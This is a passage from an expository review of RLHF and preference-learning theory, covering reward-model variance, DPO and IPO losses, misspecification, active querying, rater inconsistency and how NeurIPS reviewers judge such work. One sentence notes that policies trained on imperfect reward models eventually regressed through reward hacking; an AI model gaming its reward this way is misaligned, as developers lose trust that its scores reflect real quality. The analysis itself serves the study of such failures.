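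In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

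The comparison covers only six reward models, and the sixth was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is partly a result of the design. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain. More surprisingly, in the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, because of reward hacking.

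They also tried four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on language models with up to 3 billion. The best reward model varied from one language model to another. Training with the highest-variance reward model always raised that model's own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, so ArmoRM's score rose no more than it did with the others.

The initial variance doesn't determine how training will go, either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training can stall on mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has probability 1% and a score of 1, a mediocre one has 50% and 0.8, and a bad one has 49% and −1. The slope is 0.44 for the mediocre answer and 0.011 for the best, so training first makes the mediocre answer almost certain. By then little variance remains, and the best answer has become even rarer. If the reward model wrongly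 gives the mediocre answer −1, the initial variance is 20 times lower, but training reaches the best answer directly, and hundreds of times sooner.

Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that should do no harm. In tests with 13 reward models, the adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4. Developers still have no reliable way to pick a reward model without first using it in training.

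None of this mathematics requires human feedback. Razin and colleagues describe their analysis as "agnostic to the source of rewards", and it works for any policy that uses a softmax to turn logits into probabilities. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) applies the same bound to training on tasks with automatically checked answers, where most prompts are too easy or too hard to produce any variance in reward. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to DPO. RLHF is still a good reason to ask the question, because its developers choose among reward models using benchmarks that rank them by accuracy.

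### The choice of loss in DPO-type methods

DPO has no separate reward model, but the developer still chooses a loss function. DPO's logistic loss can be written as $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, where $z$ is how far training has raised the winning answer's log probability relative to the losing one's. This loss always falls as $z$ grows, so if each pair appears only once in the data, it sets no limit on $z$. A variant called IPO uses the squared loss $(\beta z - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $z = 1/\beta$ and rises if $z$ grows further.

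Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse these losses together. They compare the trained policy with the one that would match people's choice probabilities exactly. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's version of this ideal policy is the optimum of the usual objective with a KL penalty. When the error is small, the KL divergence between the ideal and the trained policy is at most of order

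$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{c}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the loss is above its minimum, $C$ measures coverage, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as the policy moves away from the ideal one. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as the gap grows, so a policy can have a nearly minimal loss and still be far from ideal.

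They tested this on summarization with a 770-million-parameter model and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger language model, as the judge. Under both losses, the summaries improved at a similar rate at first. With DPO's logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with IPO's squared loss it stayed stable. By the end, the average gap under DPO was 73, so training had multiplied the odds of the winning answer over the losing one by more than $10^{31}$. Under IPO the factor was about 100. The measured curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO, which makes the bound about 55 times weaker for DPO at the same $\varepsilon$ and $C$.

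The experiment tests the theory unusually directly because it measures the quantity that causes the failure in the theorem. But it covers only one task and one model, and a developer who stopped DPO at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. The squared loss also has the drawback that it matches people's choices exactly only if the probability of winning is a linear function of the difference in scores, which Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than the Bradley–Terry model.

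Classification theory already links curvature to error. But the theorem depends on the structure of DPO-type training, which uses the policy's own log probabilities as the scores, and it compares losses that developers use.

### RLHF and DPO with models that cannot fit the truth

If the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the best policy, RLHF and DPO reach the same result with unlimited data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied misspecification, where at least one of these conditions fails. They assume perfect optimization and judge both methods by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

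| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the language model represent the best policy? | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can be better, but they tie if both models have the same limits |

RLHF can outperform DPO when the policy is too simple. Suppose a language model can only change how often it gives detailed rather than brief answers, and it starts with half of each. A quarter of the detailed answers are excellent and score 10, and the rest score 0. Every brief answer scores 1. Detailed answers win only 45% of comparisons with brief ones, so with $\beta = 1$, DPO reduces their share to 45%. This happens because DPO fits the policy to wins and losses, and a win by ten points counts hardly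 more than a win by five. RLHF first learns the individual scores, and since detailed answers average 2.5 and brief ones 1, it raises the share of detailed answers to 82%.

A reward model that is weaker than the policy discards information the policy could have used. OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters and its reward model only 6 billion, which seems to favour DPO. But Shi and colleagues think a policy too simple for the task is the more common problem, because the best policy can be much more complicated than the reward it comes from.

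Their theorem for limited data leads to a similar conclusion. In a task they constructed, an answer consists of two tokens, and the part of the reward due to the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity, and its error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO has to learn a denser function that mixes the reward with the reference policy, and its error is at least of order $d/n$. With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, these bounds are about 0.19 and 1. But $d/n$ shrinks faster and is the smaller bound beyond about 29,000 comparisons, so the theorem no longer shows that RLHF is better. Another method for the reward model keeps the advantage for every $n$, but Shi and colleagues don't claim that it is computationally efficient. Both methods rely on a constraint or penalty that favours simple rewards,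 which ordinary reward-model training does not include.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments with a language model of 774 million parameters and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models beat the rewards implied by DPO, and their advantage was larger when there were fewer comparisons. The researchers used another reward model's scores as the true scores, and they acknowledge that their models were small.

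These results depend on RLHF's structure. They compare two procedures that developers choose between, and the KL penalty makes the procedures equivalent in the ideal case. A theorist working on robots could use the same results, but would have had little reason to make this comparison before DPO existed.

### RLHF as a two-level problem

The analyses above mostly treat the reward model as finished before the policy trains. In the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, the two train side by side. The reward determines the policy, the policy determines which behaviours people compare, and those comparisons determine the next reward. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, write this loop as one optimization problem inside another:

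$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from } \pi_x}\big[-\log P(\text{winner beats loser} \mid r_x)\big], \qquad \pi_x = \text{the best policy for the reward } r_x.$$

The outer problem adjusts the reward's parameters $x$ to predict people's choices, and the inner problem finds the policy. Solving the inner problem exactly at every step would be slow, and standard methods for nested problems require it to have a simpler shape than it has in reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues instead update both sets of parameters together and add a penalty to the outer loss, equal to $\lambda$ times the amount by which the policy falls short of the best one. If the outer loss varies by at most $C$, setting $\lambda = C/\delta$ ensures that the policy in an exact solution falls short by at most $\delta$. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, so making $\delta$ ten times smaller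 takes about ten times as many steps. The theorem guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where the slope is close to zero, which may not be the best solution.

Taken literally, the formulation also has a problem. The reward affects which pairs people see, so a reward can lower the outer loss by making the comparisons more predictable. In the earlier example, two answers are equally likely and one is truly better by a point. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for the true reward almost always gives the better answer, so nearly every comparison pits that answer against itself and nobody can predict the winner. The loss is lowest for a reward that puts the lead at only about 0.15 points, and the best policy for that reward gives the better answer just 81% of the time. A developer can avoid this by fitting the reward to comparisons she already has, because the reward can't change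 them.

The convergence theorem covers any problem of this two-level type, including RLHF, reward shaping, and games in which one player moves first. The RLHF experiment uses three Atari games and no language models, with preferences generated from the game score. The new algorithm did better than the 2017 method on two of the games and about equally well on the third. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) likewise presents RLHF and reward shaping as two cases of a single formulation. *PARL* (2023) points out that RLHF did raise one new difficulty for this field. In standard two-level problems the outer data don't depend on the inner solution, but in RLHF the policy produces them.

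### Stability and new prompts

A developer trains a policy on a limited set of prompts and hopes it will do well on others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study this problem through stability in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. If replacing one training prompt barely changes how the trained policy performs on any prompt, its performance on the training set is a good estimate of its performance on new prompts. They prove that the policy falls short of the best one by at most order $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithms, where $n$ is the number of training prompts.

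The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and that the policy has the matching form. It also assumes feature coverage, which here means that the part of any answer's features not covered by the $n$ training prompts shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Training by gradient steps adds an error that falls slowly as the number of steps grows. To match the $n^{-1/2}$ rate with 10,000 prompts, the theorem requires about $10^8$ steps if each step uses every prompt, and $10^{16}$ if each step uses a single prompt.

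Li, Yi and colleagues call the bound independent of dimension because the number of features doesn't appear in the rate. But the constant depends on how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. Since the features have limited length, this variation is at most of order $1/r$ when the training prompts cover $r$ independent directions. The bound is therefore at least of order $\sqrt{r/n}$, so keeping it equally small with richer features still requires more prompts.

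The analysis contains no human feedback, which is a larger gap between the theorem and its framing. The learner receives the true reward of every answer, so there are no comparisons, no inconsistent raters and no reward model that could be wrong. Under these assumptions, a single setting of the parameters is optimal for every prompt, and training can recover it exactly with enough varied prompts. This makes the problem much easier than the one OpenAI faced with InstructGPT. The theorem is about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and it would apply equally well to a reward that a computer calculates. The experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions.

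The paper concludes that RLHF can learn policies that generalize "solely from limited feedback", which goes well beyond the theorem. Its impact statement is more careful, warning that the linear reward may miss risks from more complex human preferences, and that using the guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification "could lead to an underestimation of alignment errors". It adds that a stable algorithm will faithfully reproduce any social biases in its training data.

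## Experiments on language models and human raters

Some theorists have tried their algorithms on language models, and other researchers have checked whether raters behave as the theorems assume. The reward-variance and loss-function experiments each measured a quantity from a theorem. Most of the experiments below instead compare one whole training method with another. We learn more about chatbots from these comparisons than from the synthetic tests in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, but teams often run a different method from the one they analysed.

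### Asking fewer questions

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, wanted to reduce the number of comparisons a developer pays for. They proved their result for a contextual dueling bandit whose reward is linear in $d$ known features. Like Kang, they assumed a fixed margin, $\Delta$, between the best answer to a prompt and any worse one. Their algorithm asks a person to compare two answers only if earlier comparisons give little information about how the two differ. However long it runs, its total regret is of order $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of questions is of order $d^2/\Delta^2$. With 10 features and a margin of 0.1, the regret is 1,000 and the number of questions is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many questions. The developer also has to know the margin in advance or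 search for it.

The experiment used a different algorithm, a variant of DPO called ADPO. ADPO computes the gap between the rewards that the current language model implies for two answers. If the gap is below 1.5, meaning the favoured answer has less than an 82% chance of winning, it uses the rater's label. Otherwise it uses its own prediction as the label.

These two rules can lead to different decisions. In the earlier example, answer C had beaten answer B in both of their comparisons. The bandit algorithm would request another comparison involving C, because two comparisons are so little evidence. ADPO might already score C much higher, in which case it would label the next comparison itself. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't directly apply to ADPO.

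The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* started from a version of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a public dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The paper describes the labels as human, but the dataset, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4. The score is an average over six standard benchmarks:

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
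|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without its own labels (best of three settings) | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Ji and colleagues say that ADPO matches DPO with about half the labels. That is fair, but DPO itself lost only 0.06 points when it stopped a little past halfway. ADPO's lead also comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages about 0.3 points less than DPO.

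The version in the fourth row is the most relevant to the theorem because it ignores the pairs it is confident about, as the bandit algorithm does. It did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so the improvement came from training on the model's own labels, which the theorem doesn't cover. The benchmarks also don't measure regret, since they test knowledge and reasoning rather than whether anyone prefers the answers.

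### Choosing which answers to compare

ADPO works through a ready-made list of pairs. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the language model write new answers as it learns, and treats the task as a contextual dueling bandit. The paper distinguishes learning from users, where every answer has to be good, from learning from hired raters, where only the final model matters.

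"Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs" starts from Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, draws one at random and picks the answer that this function rates highest. When hired raters compare two answers, the learner picks as the second the one whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. Nobody can run this method exactly on a language model, because the distribution is too hard to compute and there are too many possible texts to search. The practical version, SEA, replaces the distribution with 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model and chooses among 20 sampled answers. After an initial period, these networks supply about 30% of the training labels.

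The experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with a budget of 50,000 comparisons. Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, picked the winner of every comparison in place of human raters, and it also judged the final summaries. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many comparisons as online DPO without deliberate exploration to reach the same win rates.

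Two older exploration methods, APL and XPO, did less well than SEA, and their results varied with the size of the model and the rater. At 1 billion parameters, APL learned much faster than plain online DPO, but at 6.9 billion the two were almost the same. XPO had a small advantage at 1 billion and none at the larger sizes. In a further test with GPT-4o-mini instead of Skywork as the rater, APL finished behind plain online DPO and XPO finished ahead of it. SEA came first with either rater.

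Liu and colleagues also tested the distinction between users and hired raters. The strategy meant for users gave the best answers during training, while the one meant for hired raters produced a better final model from the same number of comparisons. A third strategy, which only sought information, gave the worst answers during training. One would expect these results from bandit theory. They are the clearest example in this section of an idea from the theory carrying over to language models, although the experiment did not test a bound.

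### Correcting for an unlucky sample

Both of these methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, start from the premise that it may be wrong. They keep a simple reward model, but first train a more flexible model of raters' choices, which can allow for cycles. They then fit the simple model by minimizing a corrected loss:

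$$\text{loss on labelled pairs} \;-\; \text{predicted loss on the same pairs} \;+\; \text{predicted loss on fresh pairs}.$$

Suppose the simple model's average loss is 0.60 on the labelled pairs. The flexible model predicts a loss of 0.58 for those pairs but 0.63 over many new ones. The labelled pairs were therefore a little easier than usual, so the correction adds 0.05, giving a loss of 0.65. The new pairs are easy to produce because the language model writes the answers and nobody has to label them.

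Ye and colleagues prove that when the reward or preference model is misspecified, the correction reduces the variance of the estimates and brings the policy closer to the best one. When both models are right, it makes no difference in large samples. The two added terms cancel on average, so with unlimited data the method would arrive at the same imperfect reward model as it would without them. The correction therefore makes the results less sensitive to an unlucky sample but doesn't fix the misspecification.

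The April 2025 version tested the method on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It reported that 77–81% of the method's responses were better than the baselines' on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, while gains on Reddit summaries were modest. A later version compares the method with nine others on the Anthropic data and reports win rates of 53–98%. At the lower end, the method is hardly better than the alternative. The theorem predicts the direction of the difference but not its size, so neither range tests it closely. The theorem also requires the developer to know, at least approximately, the policy that wrote the answers. That is easy for developers who use their own model, but for the Anthropic data Ye and colleagues had to rely on a separately trained model.

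### Why a separate reward model helps

RLHF usually works better than fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, even when both use the same data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that this is odd, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, and sampling answers from the language model adds none. The paper proves that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and optimization is perfect. Shi and colleagues similarly found that the methods perform equally well when the models have the same limits.

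In practice there was a gap. The researchers trained Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For offline DPO they used the comparisons directly. For online DPO they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and trained on the pair that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The loss, the starting model and the settings were the same. GPT-4o then compared the results with summaries written by people:

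| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from imitation | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of offline DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. Reward variance doesn't either, because the policy learns only which summary won and never sees the scores. The researchers tested five other explanations:

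1. Samples from the current model are valuable in themselves.
2. Offline training is worse at keeping the policy close to the reference policy.
3. Online training is easier to optimize.
4. A reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a policy can.
5. A separate reward model generalizes better to unfamiliar answers.

They found evidence that none of these explanations fully accounts for the gap, though they don't claim to have ruled them out as partial causes. The gap persisted when they added prompts and when they changed where the answers and labels came from. Separate reward models generalized better to unfamiliar answers, but they also did better on familiar ones, so something more basic probably explains both.

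Their sixth explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model learns a simple rule for judging, so reinforcement learning has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search all policies. To support this, they had reward models of different sizes pick the best of up to 25 summaries. Using a larger reward model hardly improved the results, but using a larger model to write the summaries did.

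If this is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested two such tasks. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second task, which rewarded a summary's word overlap with a reference summary that the model never saw, online DPO lowered the score slightly, from 0.354 to 0.352. A reward model can hardly learn to predict overlap with an unseen text, so online training should fail in the second task under most explanations. The two-word result is therefore more convincing, although GPT-4o also replaced the human raters in that task.

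The researchers expect online training to have no advantage when an answer is a single action, and a two-word summary is almost that. Bandit theorems treat every answer as a single action, however long it is. If the sixth explanation is correct, these theorems leave out the feature that makes a separate reward model worthwhile.

### Models in place of people

| Method | Largest model trained | Who made the comparisons | How the result was judged |
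|---|---|---|---|
| ADPO | 7 billion parameters | GPT-4 | Benchmarks |
| SEA | 6.9 billion | A reward model, or GPT-4o-mini | Mainly the same reward model |
| Ye and colleagues' correction, first version | 1.5 billion | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| Online and offline DPO | 2.8 billion | People | GPT-4o |

People made the comparisons in two of these four experiments, and no experiment had people judge the results. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that simulated feedback is so common because collecting answers from people requires a suitable interface, causes delays and gives unreliable data. A simulated rater is a reasonable way to test whether one algorithm learns from fewer comparisons than another. But when a reward model makes the comparisons, they follow a fixed hidden score by construction, so the experiment can't show whether people have such a score. Because Skywork always picks the same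 winner from the same pair, its comparisons also lack the random mistakes that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The models are also small compared with the largest InstructGPT model, and APL lost its advantage between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters.

ADPO and SEA share another limitation. Each replaces the uncertainty measure that the original algorithm uses to choose what to ask. Because the bound's conditions then don't hold, the results can't count for or against it. Good results support only the general idea of asking where the model is unsure.

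### Whether raters have stable preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested the assumption that ratings reflect genuine preferences, which holds automatically for simulated raters. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people gave scores on a 100-point scale. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 683 pairs in PRISM, 20% were inconsistent, as were 36% of the 673 in PluriHarms.

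Some inconsistent ratings are hard to explain as anything but noise. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and attributed 57% to the rater having no real preference and 32% to the rater forming a preference on the spot. They classified the ratings largely by the content of the exchange, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as no preference almost by definition. The percentages also apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent.

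In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from small groups, a size they consider typical of RLHF, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also change some verdicts. If five raters split 3 to 2, dropping two at random reverses the majority 30% of the time. Comparing the 18.6% with the rate under random removal would show how much of it is due to inconsistency.

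According to the abstract, removing inconsistent raters also moves average ratings by over 13 points. In the analysis, however, 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The consistent raters gave higher harm scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who rates everything above 90 can't be inconsistent by 15 points. The main objection to their argument is that theorists could handle unreliable raters with a richer model of noise. They reply that a standard noise model works poorly when errors are biased in one direction, but if the scale causes part of that bias, the objection is stronger than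 they allow. They respond better to the suggestion that raters were just careless, since the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Both datasets contain scores, while most of the theorems use comparisons, which people find easier to make. A rater who scores the same greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose consistently between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than scoring them, and that many raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

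If raters' comparisons are similarly unstable, the effect on the theorems depends on the kind of instability. Suppose answer A scores two points higher than B, B scores two points higher than C, and raters make a fifth of all choices at random. A then beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. Given those two rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, but the true figure is 89%. The answers are still ranked correctly, but no set of scores fits all three win rates. With more data, a pessimistic method's confidence intervals would narrow around scores that are slightly wrong.

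Sensitivity to wording, by contrast, need not violate any of the theorems' assumptions. The reward can depend on the prompt in any way the features allow, including its phrasing. If many raters reacted to the reactor prompts as that one person did, a method could learn their reactions with a small error and satisfy its guarantee. The "true reward" would then exist mathematically, but it wouldn't describe what anyone thinks about reactor safety. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters' choices also depend on what they believe the system can do. In that case the reward could change as the model improves, whereas the guarantees for online training assume it stays fixed.

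None of this weakens the counterexamples, in which methods fail even with ideal raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers check their raters by showing some of them a small subset of comparisons twice. Repeats would also distinguish two situations that look the same in pooled data. If every rater chooses at random and picks A over B 60% of the time, the same person's two answers will agree only 52% of the time. If 60% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, each person's two answers will always agree. In that case the developer has to settle a disagreement between raters, which averaging out noise won't do.

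## How reviewers judge the claimed connection

Six years before Ghafouri and colleagues published their results on inconsistent raters, a NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar objection to the main assumption in a theorem by Xu and colleagues on preference-based reinforcement learning: "It is pretty clear that real people won't satisfy it." NeurIPS published four reviews of the 2020 paper and a meta-review by the area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The reviews show what reviewers asked of this kind of theory before authors connected it to chatbots.

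### The reviews of a 2020 paper

Xu and colleagues assumed that if one policy earns more reward on average than another, its behaviour wins more than half of the comparisons between them, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in reward. Three of the four reviewers worried that the paper's assumptions were too strong. The first cited decades of research in behavioural economics and asked what would happen to the bounds if the assumption held only approximately. Xu and colleagues left that question to future work.

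The assumption can fail even if people never make mistakes. In their reply to the reviewers, Xu and colleagues gave the example of a cautious policy that always earns a reward of 0.501 and a risky one that earns 0.75 two times out of three and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.5. Someone who always prefers the higher reward will pick the risky policy's behaviour in two thirds of comparisons, although the cautious policy is slightly better on average. Even if the cautious policy always earned 0.74, a much larger advantage, it would still lose two thirds of the comparisons.

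The first reviewer wanted the theorem to cover the Bradley–Terry model. Xu and colleagues answered that the theorem covers it if the model applies to the policies' average rewards, but not if it applies to the individual behaviours that people see. In their example, raters who follow the model would choose the behaviour of the risky policy 50.04% of the time, so that policy would still win a narrow majority despite being worse.

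The area chair, who read Xu and colleagues' paper closely, had a more basic objection. The chair argued that people compare behaviours so that a learner can infer the reward function and then work out how good each policy is. Xu and colleagues instead counted each comparison as a vote for the policy behind the winning behaviour, which the chair thought "methodologically flawed". In the example, a learner that fitted Bradley–Terry scores to enough comparisons would learn how far apart the rewards 0.75, 0.501 and 0 are. It could then average the risky policy's rewards and see that the cautious policy is better.

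RLHF also fits a reward first and then looks for a policy. Later theorems support the chair. Wang and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both proved that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons of whole sequences if it knows the curve that relates score differences to win rates. Xu and colleagues therefore overstated their case when they replied that no one could recover the best policy under a Bradley–Terry model of individual behaviours, which is true only of methods that count wins between policies. But the chair's approach, like Wang and colleagues' method, needs raters who sometimes make mistakes.

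The fourth reviewer argued that anyone whose comparisons satisfied the assumption could probably have written a good reward function instead. This is less convincing, because contractors could recognize a better attempt at the simulated robot's backflip without a formula.

The first reviewer said that if the algorithm was the main contribution, Xu and colleagues needed to test it "in more than toy settings", ideally with real people. If the main contribution was the analysis, the reviewer thought the experiments were a distraction and perhaps overstated. Xu and colleagues chose the analysis. They replied that their experiments did not aim to show strong performance in real applications, and added more small tests, including some with other models of how people choose. Yet none of the four reviewers mentioned the abstract's claim that the method works on real-world problems.

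The third reviewer thought the paper had not made a case for studying preference feedback at all. This reviewer still had misgivings after reading the reply but deferred to colleagues who knew the subject better. NeurIPS accepted the paper after the chair recommended it for its technical and conceptual contribution. The chair did not believe that it made preference-based reinforcement learning more practical "at this stage", and left other researchers to judge its assumptions.

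### Acceptance after 2022

Four reviews and a meta-review of one paper from 2020 can't show how reviewers have treated claims about language models since then, and the decisions on later papers don't settle it either. NeurIPS accepted the paper by Wang and colleagues for its main conference track in 2023. In 2024, ICLR gave a spotlight, a distinction for selected papers, to the paper by Zhan and colleagues. By then its title, originally *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used "preference-based" instead of "human feedback". NeurIPS gave a spotlight to the paper by Ge and colleagues later that year.

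Reviewers judge many things when they accept a paper, and a reader can't tell afterwards how they judged each one. In their abstract, Ge and colleagues argue that learning a reward from comparisons "largely falls within the scope of social choice theory". The reviewers may have found this persuasive, or they may have doubted it but admired the proofs, as the chair did with the 2020 paper.

The reviews themselves are better evidence, and OpenReview, the website where ICLR and NeurIPS post many of theirs, makes a systematic comparison possible. Whoever attempts it would need to separate several responses that are easy to lump together as approval or criticism:

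| Response to the claimed application | Closest comment in 2020 | What it reveals about the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it without question | The second reviewer noted a "potential broad application" | The reviewer saw no need to test it |
| Calls the assumptions unrealistic | Three reviewers did | The theorem may not hold in the application |
| Asks for more realistic experiments | The first reviewer suggested larger tests and real people | The reviewer wants evidence that the algorithm works |
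| Disputes the relevance | The third reviewer questioned the significance, and the chair the practical value | The reviewer is judging the framing itself |

Experiments that a reviewer requests can make the claimed connection look stronger without testing it. A reviewer of a bandit theorem may be satisfied by good results from a simpler algorithm that the theorem doesn't cover, such as ADPO or SEA. Reviewers may not have requested the experiments on those two algorithms, since authors often include such experiments on their own initiative.

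### What the rules ask of a theorem

In 2026, NeurIPS began asking main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. NeurIPS (2026) gives reviewers the same form for all five types but different guidance on how to interpret the criteria. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission.

Reviewers should judge a theory paper mainly on whether its claims are correct. They should examine the core arguments but need not verify every line. They should weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature, and the paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments". A use-inspired paper has to meet the needs of a particular application. The use case should come from "pre-existing needs of users outside the NeurIPS community", and authors should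 not invent one to present an interesting methodological problem. In its announcement of the paper types, NeurIPS (2026) gives the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how large networks train, as an example of theory, and estimating the height of forest canopies as an example of use-inspired work.

Suppose a theorist submits a dueling-bandit algorithm with linear scores and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, and motivates it with RLHF. As a theory paper, it would be judged mostly on the proof and on how much it improves on earlier bounds. Reviewers should have few objections to linear scores and Bradley–Terry raters, which are normal assumptions in this literature, and the theorist needs no language model. Under the guidelines, she should make clear what type of theoretical contribution she is making, and reviewers of papers in general should consider whether the evidence supports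 the claims. A reviewer could use either point to challenge an overstated introduction. But the theory guidance includes no instruction to check whether the problem in the theorem is the one that developers face.

If she submitted it as a use-inspired paper, that check would be central. The use case is real, since companies do train chatbots on comparisons. Those companies may not count as outside the NeurIPS community, since OpenAI presented InstructGPT at the conference in 2022, but the people who use the chatbots certainly do. The theorem would fit poorly with the requirement that the design match the use case, because many developers train on a fixed batch and it costs them nothing extra to show a paid rater two poor answers. The batch methods of Zhan, Xiong and their colleagues would meet this requirement better.

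The rule against artificial use cases seems written to address the worry that a theorist has relabeled an old problem. The author will presumably choose "theory", though, so the rule will rarely apply to the papers most likely to raise that worry.

Negative results are an exception, because their application affects the verdict. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a negative result about something few people need is not significant, so Li and Yan's proof that an exploration method can get stuck is more significant if developers use such methods. The result must also contradict a popular belief. By that standard, Ge and colleagues' finding about unanimous preferences has a better claim to significance than their finding about majorities, which was less surprising. A negative result doesn't have to include a remedy.

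Reviewers have a good reason not to require experiments from theorists. A theory paper often includes an algorithm only to prove that a certain rate is possible, and nobody intends to run it. If a reviewer had insisted on an implementation, Zhan and colleagues would have had to replace their intractable optimization step with something practical, and the experiment would mostly have tested the replacement.

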